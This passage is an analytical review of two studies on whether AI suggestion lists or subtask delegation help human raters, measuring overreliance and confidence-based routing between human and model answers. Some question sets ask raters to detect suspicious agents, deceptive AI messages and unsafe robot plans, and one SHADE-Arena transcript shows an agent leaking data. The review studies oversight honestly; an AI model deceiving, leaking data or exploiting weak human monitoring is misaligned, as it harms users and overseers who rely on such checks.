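| **All** | **122** | **43** | **47** | **36** | **46** |

Outside the 17 deception questions, the three human conditions scored almost the same, with delegation two questions ahead. Top-2's four-question lead over unassisted raters came entirely from the deception questions. Delegation finished last overall because it lost nine questions there.

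The score of zero under delegation is surprising because GPT-5-mini wrote the final answers, and it had got 14 of these 17 questions right on its own. Random guessing would have got about eight or nine right, and always answering "not suspicious" should have been correct for any innocent transcripts in the selection. The splits left out the question of whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, and a score this far below chance suggests that some of the final answers didn't address it either. The result is a serious warning about using delegation for oversight with a generic prompt. But it comes from one way of splitting one kind of question, so it's a poor guide to how delegation compares with lists on a factual question.

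Counting individual responses on the other 105 questions gives a somewhat different result. Unassisted raters were right 24.8% of the time, raters with lists 33.3% and raters with delegation 30.6%. Both methods improve accuracy by this measure, which matches the paper's introduction, and lists have a small lead. Which method comes first therefore depends on whether individual responses or majority answers are counted, and neither lead is large enough to rely on.

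Dropping sources after seeing the results can produce almost any ranking. If GPQA Diamond were dropped along with the deception questions, delegation would lead by 35 questions to 28 for each of the other two conditions. The deception questions are set apart because something identifiable went wrong with them, which isn't true of every source where a method did badly.

#### Gains and losses by source

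Delegation helped most on QuALITY, where it produced four more correct answers than unassisted raters, and on FACTS Search and Humanity's Last Exam, where it produced two more on each. Xu and colleagues report gains of 25, 10 and 18 percentage points, respectively. The FACTS Search result is the most interesting because people answered about half of the subtasks and the joint answers beat both the unassisted raters and the model. On QuALITY, delegation only matched the model's own score of ten, as expected when the model does nearly all the work.

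With the lists, raters got three more questions right on QuALITY and two more on Humanity's Last Exam, but three fewer on FACTS Search and two fewer on BIG-Bench. With three raters per question, one person's answer can often change the majority, so a difference of two or three questions could easily be due to chance.

The largest loss outside the deception sets was on GPQA Diamond, where raters answered six questions correctly unassisted but only one with delegation. The order of the options may have inflated the unassisted score. The right answer to every GPQA question appeared first on the screen, because the original data stored it there and the interface kept the order, so a tired rater who always picked the first option would have scored full marks.

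Xu and colleagues tested for this by comparing how often people chose the first option. Raters chose it 38.2% of the time on GPQA, where it was always correct, and 20.9% of the time on other multiple-choice questions, where the order was random. Xu and colleagues interpret the gap as a position bias too small to matter. But 38.2% is also almost exactly the raters' accuracy on GPQA, and the comparison can't separate people who knew the answer from people who favoured the top of the list. Separating them would require shuffling the GPQA options.

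### Accuracy when the model was right and when it was wrong

Xu and colleagues also divided the 122 questions into the 46 that GPT-5-mini got right and the 76 it got wrong. The first two rows below are their figures for individual responses. The last two are calculated from their results for each source and leave out the deception questions.

| | Unassisted | Top-2 | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
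| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| Model right, no deception questions (32) | 37.5% | 59.4% | 51.6% |
| Model wrong, no deception questions (73) | 19.2% | 21.9% | 21.4% |

The lists raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points when it was wrong (p = 0.213, not significant). Delegation did not significantly change accuracy in either case. Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's answers made people rely on them too much, and that delegation avoided this because raters answered subtasks "without viewing model answers directly".

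That explanation of the delegation result has two problems. First, the delegation interface did show raters the model's proposed answers to the subtasks. Second, once the deception questions are excluded, delegation shows much the same lopsided pattern as the lists, with accuracy rising by 14 points where the model was right and by 2 where it was wrong. The deception questions had hidden this pattern because the model got 14 of the 17 right and delegation failed on all of them. The 14-point gain is weak evidence, since it is only just significant even if one treats every response as independent. But there is no good evidence here that delegation protects people from the model's mistakes.

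### Does the pattern prove overreliance?

The argument that raters relied too much on the lists is based on the gap between 17.4 and 5.3 points and on how often raters took the suggestions. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, raters who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, and those who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time.

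Individual accuracy on the questions the model got wrong rose from 19.3% to 24.6%. It should have fallen if the lists had mainly led people to abandon right answers. Majority answers fit that explanation slightly better, since the number of these questions with a right majority fell from 19 to 17 out of 76. That number fell from six to two on FACTS Search and rose by a net two across the other sets.

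Even raters who used a list perfectly would gain more where the model is right. Someone who carefully checks both candidates benefits when one of them is right, but when both are wrong, the list at best makes no difference. To tell careful use from blind acceptance, we would need to know how often the lists contained a right answer, which Xu and colleagues don't report.

The two gains differ by 12.1 points, but the published intervals imply a 95% range of roughly −2 to 26 for that difference. As Gelman (2005) pointed out in *The difference*, one effect can be statistically significant and another not without the difference between them being significant, and that applies here. The true range is probably wider, because the published intervals treat each response as independent, although the same people answered many questions and three people answered each question.

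The 61% adoption rate overstates how often people followed a wrong suggestion, because 22% of the adopted answers were correct. Xu and colleagues classified questions by the model's most common standalone answer, but the list held two candidates, and sometimes one of them was correct. Only about 48% of the responses in this group followed a wrong suggestion (78% of the 61%), so the paper's own figures don't support its statement that people adopted incorrect AI answers "more often than not".

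Some of that 48% would have given the same wrong answer without help. Hard questions often have a tempting mistake that both people and models make, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often unassisted raters gave the answers the model suggested. The comparison between adopters and rejecters has a similar flaw, because people who reject a suggestion may already know more about the question.

Recording people's answers before they saw the advice would have settled much of this. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as overreliance only if the person was right at first, received wrong advice and switched. This excludes someone who was wrong from the start and stayed wrong. The older definition, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, includes both people because it depends only on the advice and the final answer. Xu and colleagues' data can show overreliance in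 the traditional sense but not in the stricter one.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways a person can fail to rely on AI appropriately. The person may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or may follow it at a reasonable rate but on the wrong questions. It measures the first failure against an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's and the AI's answers and chooses between them as well as the available information allows.

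In Xu and colleagues' data, an unassisted individual was wrong where the model was right in 78 of 366 responses, and right where the model was wrong in 44. A rater who couldn't tell these cases apart would therefore have done best to take the model's answer every time. The raters' adoption rate fell by only 16 points when the model was wrong, so poor judgment about when to follow it seems to have been a bigger problem than following it too often. Urging such people to trust the AI less would probably make them less accurate, while helping them check its suggestions could make them more accurate.

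None of this rules out overreliance on the lists. Average accuracy can rise slightly even if some people abandon right answers, because others find new ones. Of the 191 low-confidence questions, Xu and colleagues identified 15 on which both suggestions were wrong and the majority answer was right without assistance but wrong with it. Some of those reversals may be due to chance, since different people answered each time, but it would be surprising if all of them were. When Shi and colleagues later tested altered versions of both methods, accuracy did fall on questions the model got wrong. Overreliance in the first study is therefore likely on some questions, but its overall size is unknown.

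### Four questions gained by routing

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a router, which chooses between the human's answer and the model's, could make better use of human answers given with or without assistance. They tried three main rules. The first used the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. The second also required the human's confidence to be above a separate threshold. The third used the human answer when the model's confidence was both below a threshold and no higher than the human's.

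The best result on the 952 test questions was 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone, a gain of four questions (three from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond). Even this gain is slightly overstated, because Xu and colleagues picked the best rule after seeing the test results. Assistance made no visible difference, with 69.3% for top-2 and 69.2% for delegation. There was little room for a difference, because they collected assisted answers for only 122 of the questions and used the model's answer for the other 830.

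Oracle accuracy was 77.8%. The 8.9 points above the model's own score are 85 questions that only the humans got right, and the router sent just nine of them to people. The model's average confidence shows why:

| Who was right | Questions | Model's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the model | 266 | 0.77 |
| Only the humans | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

The model's confidence was lowest on the questions that both it and the humans got wrong. A router that sends low-confidence questions to humans sends these first, which gains nothing. Raising the threshold to include questions where humans could help also starts to include the much larger group that only the model got right. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test answers, would have scored only 69.5%, six questions more than the model alone.

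The problem was worst on the deception questions. They made up 19% of the test set but accounted for 28 of the 85 questions that only humans got right. Of those 28, 14 came from SHADE-Arena, whose labels are doubtful. On the three deception sources, all 19 confidence measures that Xu and colleagues tried, and all 20 rescaled versions, had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. On the 191 low-confidence questions from all eight sources, the best measure reached 0.81. Part of that score probably reflects differences between sources, since the model got most of the selected QuALITY questions right and none of those from Humanity's Last Exam.

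On the 122 low-confidence questions alone, all three routed conditions were significantly more accurate than both the humans and the AI in the statistical model for individual responses (p < .001), with no difference among the three. The model estimates their odds of a right answer at 2.6 to 2.8 times the AI's. That is hard to believe because the best routed conditions had raw scores between 39% and 40% against the AI's 37.7%, which makes their odds less than 1.1 times the AI's. Adjusting for differences between questions and raters can raise such a ratio, but rarely by so much. The same analysis applied to majority answers showed no significant differences.

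The study was also too small to reliably detect the effect it found. Xu and colleagues had planned for 1,500 questions, enough to detect a gain like the one in Jain and colleagues' data, where the combination scored 89.3% and the AI 87.7%. They collected 1,586 but set 40% aside for calibration, and the gain was only a quarter of that size. They estimated that they had a 5.4% chance of detecting it, barely above the test's 5% false-positive rate. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a gain of four questions from no gain, but it does show that these routers recovered very little of the 8.9 points available.

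The possible gain with another model is unknown, because every result here depends on GPT-5-mini. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5* described it as a smaller, faster version of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). The leading models that Hong (2026) tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* were several generations newer. A stronger model would leave fewer mistakes for lay raters to correct, and its confidence might be a better or a worse guide to where those mistakes are. Most of the questions also came from public sources, so GPT-5-mini may have seen some of the answers in training, which would make people look less useful here than they would be on new questions.

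## The second comparison: safety-related judgements

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a test of both forms of assistance on 3,957 questions, compared with the 122 behind the first study's assisted results. For each question they collected three judgements without help, three with a list and three with subtask delegation, a total of 35,613 judgements from 416 people. The two studies aren't independent, since Rishub Jain led both and they share several other researchers. But the second used different models, mostly different questions and redesigned versions of both methods.

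### Questions chosen to leave room for people

| Question set | What the rater decides | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Which of four answers to a question about a culture are true | 1,227 |
| Attune | Which of two AI replies a user preferred | 800 |
| SafeAgentBench | Whether a household robot should do a task or refuse | 640 |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 464 |
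| BBEH-Safety | The answer to a reasoning puzzle | 300 |
| FACTS | The answer to a factual question that needs a web search | 300 |
| Diff-Aware | A question of bias or fairness, based on laws and medical sources | 120 |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously | 106 |

Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty candidate sets, looking for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected sets most often because the model already did too well. On one task, spotting hidden backdoors in code, it was right 95.8% of the time, so people could have corrected at most 4.2% of its answers. The results therefore describe tasks on which models still make many mistakes, and people may be able to add much less on a typical oversight task.

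### The redesigned methods

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the lists of up to three candidates, which raters saw in random order without confidence scores. Gemini 3 Flash Preview ran the delegation.

The new form of delegation ties each step to a stated objective, because the subtasks in the first study's deception tasks had lost their connection to the question. It can also run for several rounds, and the rater reviews the combined answer at the end, which nobody did in the first study.

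Testing each method with only one model saved money, but because the models differed, the study can't show whether lists or delegation work better. Any difference in results could come from using Sonnet for one and Gemini for the other, rather than from the methods themselves. Each method can only be compared with unassisted raters and with the model it used.

### Two errors that distorted the first results

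Shi and colleagues found two errors in their data that had made the comparison between conditions unfair. The first was the oversized unassisted panel on FACTS. Ratings collected before the researchers built their rating platform had no label for the type of assistance, so the software counted those ratings as unassisted until the researchers removed them.

The second error was in the program that read the answers to CulturalBench, which asks for four true-or-false judgements. The program accepted "1: TRUE" but silently discarded "1. TRUE" and other reasonable formats. It discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings but only 0.08% of those with delegation, because the delegation interface constrained what people could enter. Many unassisted panels were therefore missing a voter, which accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage on this set. A more flexible program recovered 1,376 of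 the 11,043 ratings, giving every condition three ratings per question.

One error favoured the unassisted raters and the other favoured delegation. A table of percentages would not have shown either error, and both were larger than many of the effects that such studies try to measure.

### Small averages and large differences between question sets

After these corrections, majority answers were right on 62.5% of all questions without help, 61.7% with top-3 lists and 64.5% with delegation. Sonnet alone scored 65.3%, and Gemini about 63.4%.

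These averages hide large changes on individual sets. Both methods raised accuracy on Diff-Aware by more than 30 percentage points, but the lists lowered it by 26.3 points on FACTS and by 6.2 on Liar's Bench. The pattern is much the same in the table below, which gives majority accuracy on the 3,163 questions that Shi and colleagues held out for testing their routers.

| Question set | Questions | Unassisted | Top-3 | Delegation | Sonnet alone | Gemini alone |
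|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | 1,227 | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| SafeAgentBench | 511 | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.1% | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Attune | 412 | 46.1% | 50.2% | 44.7% | 53.4% | 48.8% |
| Liar's Bench | 371 | 46.9% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 42.6% |
| FACTS | 240 | 80.4% | 53.3% | 76.7% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| BBEH-Safety | 238 | 39.9% | 41.6% | 48.3% | 49.2% | 47.1% |
| SHADE-Arena | 106 | about 61% | 66.0% | 71.7% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
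| Diff-Aware | 58 | 37.9% | 69.0% | 72.4% | 84.5% | 72.4% |
| **All** | **3,163** | **64.6%** | **63.3%** | **66.5%** | **67.0%** | **64.9%** |

On Diff-Aware, people did badly alone and both models did far better, so raters gained by moving towards the model's answers. On FACTS, unassisted people were already right 80% of the time. They are very unlikely to have known such obscure facts from memory, so most of them probably searched the web. The model that wrote the lists of suggestions couldn't search, so raters who chose from a list instead of searching would have used a worse method.

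Delegation meets the definition of complementarity here because it scored 66.5%, higher than either unassisted people or Gemini. But its lead over Gemini, about 50 questions, depends on CulturalBench, where delegation beat Gemini by 71 questions and unassisted people beat Gemini by 49. On the other seven sets together, delegation did slightly worse than Gemini alone.

As in the first study, voting reduced the benefit of assistance. Individual raters averaged about 58.9% accuracy without help, 60.8% with lists and 63.7% with delegation, when the published results are weighted by the number of questions in each set. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy by nearly six points without help, but by less than three with either form of assistance. The lists therefore made the average rater about two points more accurate but the average panel about one point less accurate, probably because raters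 who saw the same suggestions made some of the same mistakes.

Assistance also affected how long people took. Shi and colleagues timed every answer and found that large increases in completion time did not consistently come with higher accuracy. Assistance can improve both speed and accuracy. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, gave 66 law students AI recommendations on debt-collection cases, one for each legal requirement, with quotations from the case file. Assisted students were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. Legal experts had decided in advance how to split each case, and each recommendation pointed to the evidence needed to check it.

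### Accuracy where the model was wrong

The overall scores hide two large changes in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues sorted the 3,957 questions by whether the relevant model, answering alone, was right. They report the figures for questions it got wrong. The other figures follow from their overall results and reported gains.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Top-3, where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
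| Top-3, where Sonnet was right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Delegation, where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Delegation, where Gemini was right | about 78% | about 89% |

When the model was right, panels gained 7.3 points from lists and 11.5 from delegation. When it was wrong, assisted panels lost about two-fifths of the right answers that unassisted panels gave.

This is much stronger evidence of overreliance than the first study's results for lists, where accuracy rose slightly even on the questions the model got wrong. People who checked each suggestion and ignored the bad ones should have done no worse than people without suggestions.

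The SafeAgentBench results matter for oversight because assisted raters were more willing to approve plans, including dangerous ones. On detailed plans that a robot should have refused, unassisted panels were right 89.7% of the time. Accuracy on these plans fell to 81.2% with lists and 84.9% with delegation, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

#### Differences between the groups of raters

Shi and colleagues describe all these comparisons as observational, because their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random. Within each question set, every person worked in only one condition, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people supplied the unassisted ratings for SafeAgentBench, about 175 judgements each, so the 89.7% figure depends heavily on those 11.

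Still, differences in general ability are unlikely to explain the main pattern. If the assisted raters had been less able, they should have done worse on both kinds of question, but they did better where the model was right. Random assignment might change the size of the two effects but probably wouldn't remove them.

#### The missing search tool

A less obvious problem is that, on FACTS and CulturalBench, Sonnet and Gemini could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting people. A question can therefore count as one that "the model got right" even though the rater saw a wrong suggestion.

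On the 240 held-out FACTS questions, unassisted panels got 193 right and panels with lists got 128, a net loss of 65. Sonnet with search got only 45 questions wrong, and unassisted panels got 24 of those right. Even if panels with lists got all 24 wrong, at least 41 of the 65 lost answers must be on questions that Sonnet with search got right.

Most of the damage on FACTS is therefore in the group of questions where the model's help appears beneficial. As a result, the reported 7.3-point gain understates what people gain from correct advice, and the drop from 36.7% to 20.6% leaves out many of the right answers that people probably lost to incorrect advice.

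### How much the lists reduced the opportunity

Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of all questions. Opportunity, the share that the human gets right and the model gets wrong, is that figure multiplied by human accuracy on those questions:

without help: 0.347 × 0.367 ≈ 12.7%
with top-3 lists: 0.347 × 0.206 ≈ 7.1%

Adding each result to Sonnet's own accuracy gives the oracle accuracy:

without help: 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%
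with top-3 lists: 65.3% + 7.1% ≈ 72.4%

The lists changed human accuracy by less than one point but reduced the best possible combined score by more than five points. People could have corrected about 500 of Sonnet's mistakes without help, but only about 280 with the lists.

By the same calculation, opportunity under delegation drops from 13.2% to about 8.0% and oracle accuracy from 76.6% to about 71.4%, even though human accuracy rose by two points. The extra human accuracy would have added 0.7 points of opportunity if people's errors had overlapped with Gemini's as much as before, but the increase in shared errors removed about 5.9 points.

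Whether this loss matters in practice depends on the router, because delegation also cut the risk (the share of questions that only the model got right) from 14.2% to about 6.9%. If a router selects human answers at the same rates with and without assistance, the unassisted answers give better results only when it picks the human answer at least 1.4 times as often on opportunity questions as on risk questions. Lists, however, made people slightly less accurate overall, so even a router that chose at random would do better with the unassisted answers.

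Shi and colleagues also compared human help with help from a second model. On the held-out questions, a perfect router could reach 79.1% by choosing between Sonnet and unassisted people, but only 74.9% by choosing between Sonnet and Gemini, because the two models make more of the same mistakes. The 72.4% for people with lists is lower than both, although it comes from the full set of questions, where scores are about a point lower. Once people had seen Sonnet's suggestions, they seem to have added no more to Sonnet's answers than a second model would have.

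#### Opportunity that comes from chance

Some of the measured opportunity cannot be used. Attune and Liar's Bench each offer two options, and both people and models scored close to 50% on them. Two judges who each flipped a coin would disagree half the time, and one of them would be right whenever they did. This would be measured as an opportunity of 25%, but no router could use it, because nothing about a question would show which judge was right.

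On the held-out questions, Attune and Liar's Bench account for about a third of the opportunity with Sonnet. Some of that opportunity is probably real, since people were reliably better on some types of deception question. But on Attune, the right answer is the one preferred by the person who had the original conversation, and the raters didn't see the earlier parts of that conversation, so a "correction" may often be a lucky guess.

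### What routing recovered

Shi and colleagues tested a confidence threshold like the first study's, a rule that picks whichever source is more confident, and a rule that predicts from both confidence scores how likely each source is to be right. With confidence measured by how often repeated answers agree, the best results on the held-out questions were:

| Model | Model alone | Best router, unassisted people | Best router, assisted people | Perfect router, unassisted people |
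|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet (top-3) | 67.0% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini (delegation) | 64.9% | 65.7% | 66.2% | 78.1% |

The best router answered about 30 more questions correctly than Sonnet alone. Only people had answered more than 380 questions correctly, so the router achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain. In percentage points, its gain was still more than twice that in the first study. All of the net gain came from FACTS and CulturalBench, while gains and losses on the other six sets roughly cancelled out. For Gemini with delegation, the best router scored slightly lower than the assisted people did without routing.

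Shi and colleagues got worse results in a broader test of 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, rescaling method and human–model pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, routers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human or the model alone. This standard is demanding because which of the two is better varies, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which to use. But a router that can't meet it is mostly failing to identify which source is better for each question.

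The main reason is that confidence predicted correctness only moderately well. The AUROC of the models' stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement among the human raters reached only 0.64. Rescaling made the confidence scores better calibrated overall but not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

With Gemini, the threshold rule used the human answer on only 54 of 3,163 questions, and the prediction rule never used it. The rule that picked the more confident source made 86 of the 418 available human corrections. It used the model's answer in a tie, so when all five of the model's sampled answers agreed, it kept that answer even if three people unanimously chose another. On the unsafe household tasks, this blocked 39 corrections of Sonnet's mistakes.

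Shi and colleagues also tried routing questions by their content. They gave a language model written rules based on the strengths that people and AI had shown in the first study, such as sending questions about easily searched facts to people. On average, this router scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. This router and the rule based on agreement both missed about 59% of the available human corrections on the household-robot and deception sets, where corrections matter most for safety, compared with 3–4% on the other five sets.

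Access to a model's internal states didn't solve the problem either. With Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model whose internal states researchers can read, several trained routers improved results on some sets, but none did so consistently. Some had mostly learned which source to trust for a whole set rather than for each item. On FACTS, where Qwen was right 7.9% of the time and people 80.4%, the best routers were exactly as accurate as the people alone.

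#### Routing did not undo the overreliance

A router could in principle make overreliance harmless by discarding people's answers on the questions where they had copied the model. Shi and colleagues tested this with individual raters on seven of the sets, using the rule that picks the more confident source. The router kept the model's answer on 60–70% of questions. This removed most of the benefit of assistance where the model was right, because the router already had the right answer.

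On questions the model got wrong, combined answers were still less accurate with assistance than without it, by 7.2 points for lists and 1.7 points for delegation, although the delegation result could be due to chance. Delegation also made raters more confident, so the router chose them more often. Overall, combining Gemini with raters who had delegation was 0.5 points less accurate than combining it with unassisted raters (95% interval −1.7 to +0.6).

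### Why delegation looked safer in the first study

Xu and colleagues reported that delegation avoided the overreliance they saw with lists. In their data, delegation raised accuracy by 1.2 points on questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong, with a 95% interval from −6.2 to +8.7. In the second study, accuracy on such questions fell by 14.4 points. That drop is far enough outside the interval that chance alone probably doesn't explain it, even if the interval is somewhat too narrow.

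One possible cause is how much of the work the model had already done. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtask answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. Raters there were mostly reviewing Gemini's work and could finish by agreeing with it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-mini had also answered 80% of the steps in the first study. Delegation also slightly raised accuracy on CulturalBench, and Shi and colleagues don't give the share of pre-filled answers for the other sets.

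The final review is a more important difference. In the first study, raters could accept a wrong step, but they never saw a drafted final answer. In the second study, Gemini drafted the final answer and the rater decided whether to submit it. This review gave raters a chance to catch bad answers, but the results suggest that they approved too many drafts.

Accuracy also had less room to fall in the first study. Xu and colleagues had chosen the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. On those it got wrong, unassisted people were right only 19.3% of the time, compared with 36.2% in the second study. Delegation removed about two-fifths of these right answers in the second study, a fall of 14.4 points. The same proportional loss in the first study would have been a fall of about 7.7 points. This is only just outside the first study's interval, so the harder questions could explain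 much of the difference between the studies.

Choosing low-confidence questions may also have changed the advice. When a model has low confidence, it often gives a different answer on another attempt, so splitting the question provides another chance of a correct answer. The second study also included questions that Gemini answered wrongly in the same way every time, and the interface would have shown raters these mistakes as confident, pre-filled answers.

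In the first study, delegation failed on the deception questions, which also hid its gains where the model was right. The redesigned method avoided this failure. With delegation, panels correctly answered 71.7% of the held-out questions about suspicious agents, the same as Gemini alone, and 48.0% of those about deceptive messages, compared with Gemini's 42.6%. Stating the objective and tying each step to it probably accounted for much of the improvement, though the new model and the final review may also have helped.

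The second study is the better guide to how people respond when they review an AI's pre-filled steps and final answer, because it has far more questions and measures human accuracy from answers that people actually submitted. To find out which change caused the overreliance, researchers would need to use one model and one set of questions, assign raters at random, and separately vary whether the steps are pre-filled and whether the person or the model gives the final answer.

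## Why raters changed their answers: evidence from individual questions

Without such an experiment, the best clues to the causes come from individual questions. In both comparisons, researchers picked questions on which help seemed to matter and looked at what the assisted raters had seen. This method can suggest causes but can't test them. Different people answered with and without help, so the researchers never saw a rater change an answer. They also collected only answers and confidence ratings, not the raters' reasons.

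Chance also produces striking examples. Suppose people get a question right half the time, with or without help. Three unassisted raters will all be right and three assisted raters all wrong on one such question in 64. If a quarter of the 3,957 questions in the second study were like this, about 15 would look like complete reversals for each form of assistance. Shi and colleagues chose three of their examples from a ranking of questions by effect size, which makes chance reversals like these more likely to be chosen.

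Such a ranking also favours questions with wrong labels. Shi and colleagues rejected two other questions for this reason. In one, from SHADE-Arena, the transcript showed an agent leaking data, so assisted raters who accepted the model's verdict that the agent was suspicious only appeared to rely on it too much. According to the label on the other, a household robot should refuse to slice a potato without guidance, which is debatable.

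### Suggestions that are quick to check

Xu and colleagues sorted 77 of their 191 low-confidence questions into four groups, according to whether either suggestion was right and what the majority of raters with the list answered:

| Suggestions | Majority answer with the list | Questions | Largest sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | Right anyway | 18 | BIG-Bench (7), FACTS Search (5) |
| Both wrong | Wrong, but right without the list | 15 | FACTS Search (8), BIG-Bench (5) |
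| One right | Right, but wrong without the list | 24 | QuALITY (10), BIG-Bench (5) |
| One right | Wrong | 20 | QuALITY (7), BIG-Bench (4) |

The first two rows suggest that bad lists considerably reduced accuracy. Both suggestions were wrong on 33 questions. Unassisted majorities were right on at least 15 of these, and majorities who saw the list got 15 of those wrong. The list group therefore lost at least 45% of the right answers, though some of that loss is probably chance. The sorting is also flawed, because five of the 33 questions ask whether an AI's behaviour is suspicious, yes or no, and two different answers to a yes/no question can't both be wrong. Either the model gave the same answer twice or the researchers used another standard for these questions.

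Xu and colleagues think the main pattern is that a suggestion helps when checking it takes little effort, as with the long stories in QuALITY. A reader may miss a detail the first time but can find it quickly once they know from a suggestion what to look for.

The QuALITY results fit this account, but raters could also have improved by taking GPT-5-mini's leading answer without opening the story, since the model alone did better on QuALITY than unassisted people. The effort of checking also doesn't explain why raters passed over a correct suggestion on seven QuALITY questions. Xu and colleagues propose that these raters had already formed a strong opinion from their own reading, but nobody recorded the raters' opinions before the suggestions appeared.

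The same doubt applies to the deception questions in the third group. Xu and colleagues think a suggestion that the AI was misbehaving made people look again at conduct they would otherwise have dismissed. But all six transcripts in that group showed a malicious AI, so people who answered "suspicious" whenever the list included a reason to would also have got them right. A better test is whether lists also help people recognize when the AI is not malicious, but this group contains no such transcripts.

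#### The costs and benefits of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) directly tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects overreliance. They argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of being right, and accept the answer if checking doesn't seem worth it.

Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the route to the suggested exit highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, this route went through a wall.

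The highlighted route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which take the most work to solve alone, but made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit on small and medium mazes. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") did not reduce overreliance on the largest mazes, presumably because following it is tedious. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze also reduced overreliance. In a small follow-up, the route changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

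This is good evidence that overreliance depends on effort and reward, at least with mazes. If the same is true of question answering, the 2026 raters had little reason to check hard questions. Shi and colleagues, for example, paid $15 for a session of about an hour and report no bonus for right answers. But a maze route that goes through a wall is visibly and conclusively wrong. A bad argument that a message is deceptive contains no mistake as easy to spot, so making the argument easier to read might not help people reject it.

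Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos propose a rival account in *To Trust or to Think*, that people rarely analyse each suggestion and instead develop general rules about when to follow the AI. The same people accepted more wrong exits on medium mazes than on small ones, which counts somewhat against this account, but a general rule such as "trust the AI when the maze is big" would produce the same result.

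### Suggestions that replace careful work

The 15 questions on which a bad list seemed to mislead people include some that are tedious rather than difficult. One type asks for the value of a deeply nested Boolean expression, a long true-or-false formula with brackets inside brackets, which a patient person can work out alone. Xu and colleagues think that a suggested answer, even a wrong one, gives people a way to skip that work.

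Avoiding effort is one possible reason raters changed their answers. Eight of the 15 come from FACTS Search, where the work is searching the web. The large drop on FACTS in the second study, where the lists came from a model that couldn't search, also fits this explanation. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an experiment with 80 crowdworkers, found that people who read a model's explanation checked claims faster than people who used a search engine, and about as accurately, but relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that a model's explanation also made people more likely to accept AI answers that were lists or summaries, which are harder to check than single facts.

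Tedium can't be the whole explanation, because lookups and logic puzzles also appear among the 18 questions on which people resisted a bad list. FACTS Search and BIG-Bench together supplied 13 of the questions on which people seemed to be misled and 12 of the 18 on which they weren't. Xu and colleagues noticed that in many of the 18, one suggestion was close to the right answer, so people could easily correct it. How close a suggestion is to the right answer may therefore matter more than how tedious the question is.

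Other questions in the misled group, such as which caption for a *New Yorker* cartoon is funniest or which films are most alike, involve almost no tedious work. A person who gives up their own view of a joke has trusted the AI where their own judgement was probably better, rather than skipped a long calculation.

Neither study can show whether raters did less work, because neither reports what they searched for. Shi and colleagues don't know whether their raters used the web at all.

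### The first answer, the better argument or a shared mistake

Xu and colleagues also suggest that people anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second. Their evidence is only seven BIG-Bench and GPQA questions on which raters passed over a correct suggestion, which was often listed second.

But GPT-5-mini's first answer was usually wrong on the low-confidence questions, so when a list included a right answer, it would often be second. To show anchoring, we would also need to know how often the right answer came second on the questions where raters chose it. The order also reflected the model's ranking, so the first answer may have attracted people because it was more plausible rather than because of its position.

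Position can influence choices. In 2009, Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, began to shuffle answers with tied scores instead of listing them by age. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment. Users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. However, the preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page, and the lists in the 2026 studies had only two or three.

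The second study is a better test because it put the candidates in random order and hid their ranks. Shi and colleagues looked at responses where the model's top candidate was wrong, another candidate was right, and the rater chose from the list. Raters picked the right candidate in only 11% of these responses on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. Both sets offer two possible answers, so a rater who always took the first candidate would have been right about half the time. Something other than position must have drawn raters to the model's top candidate.

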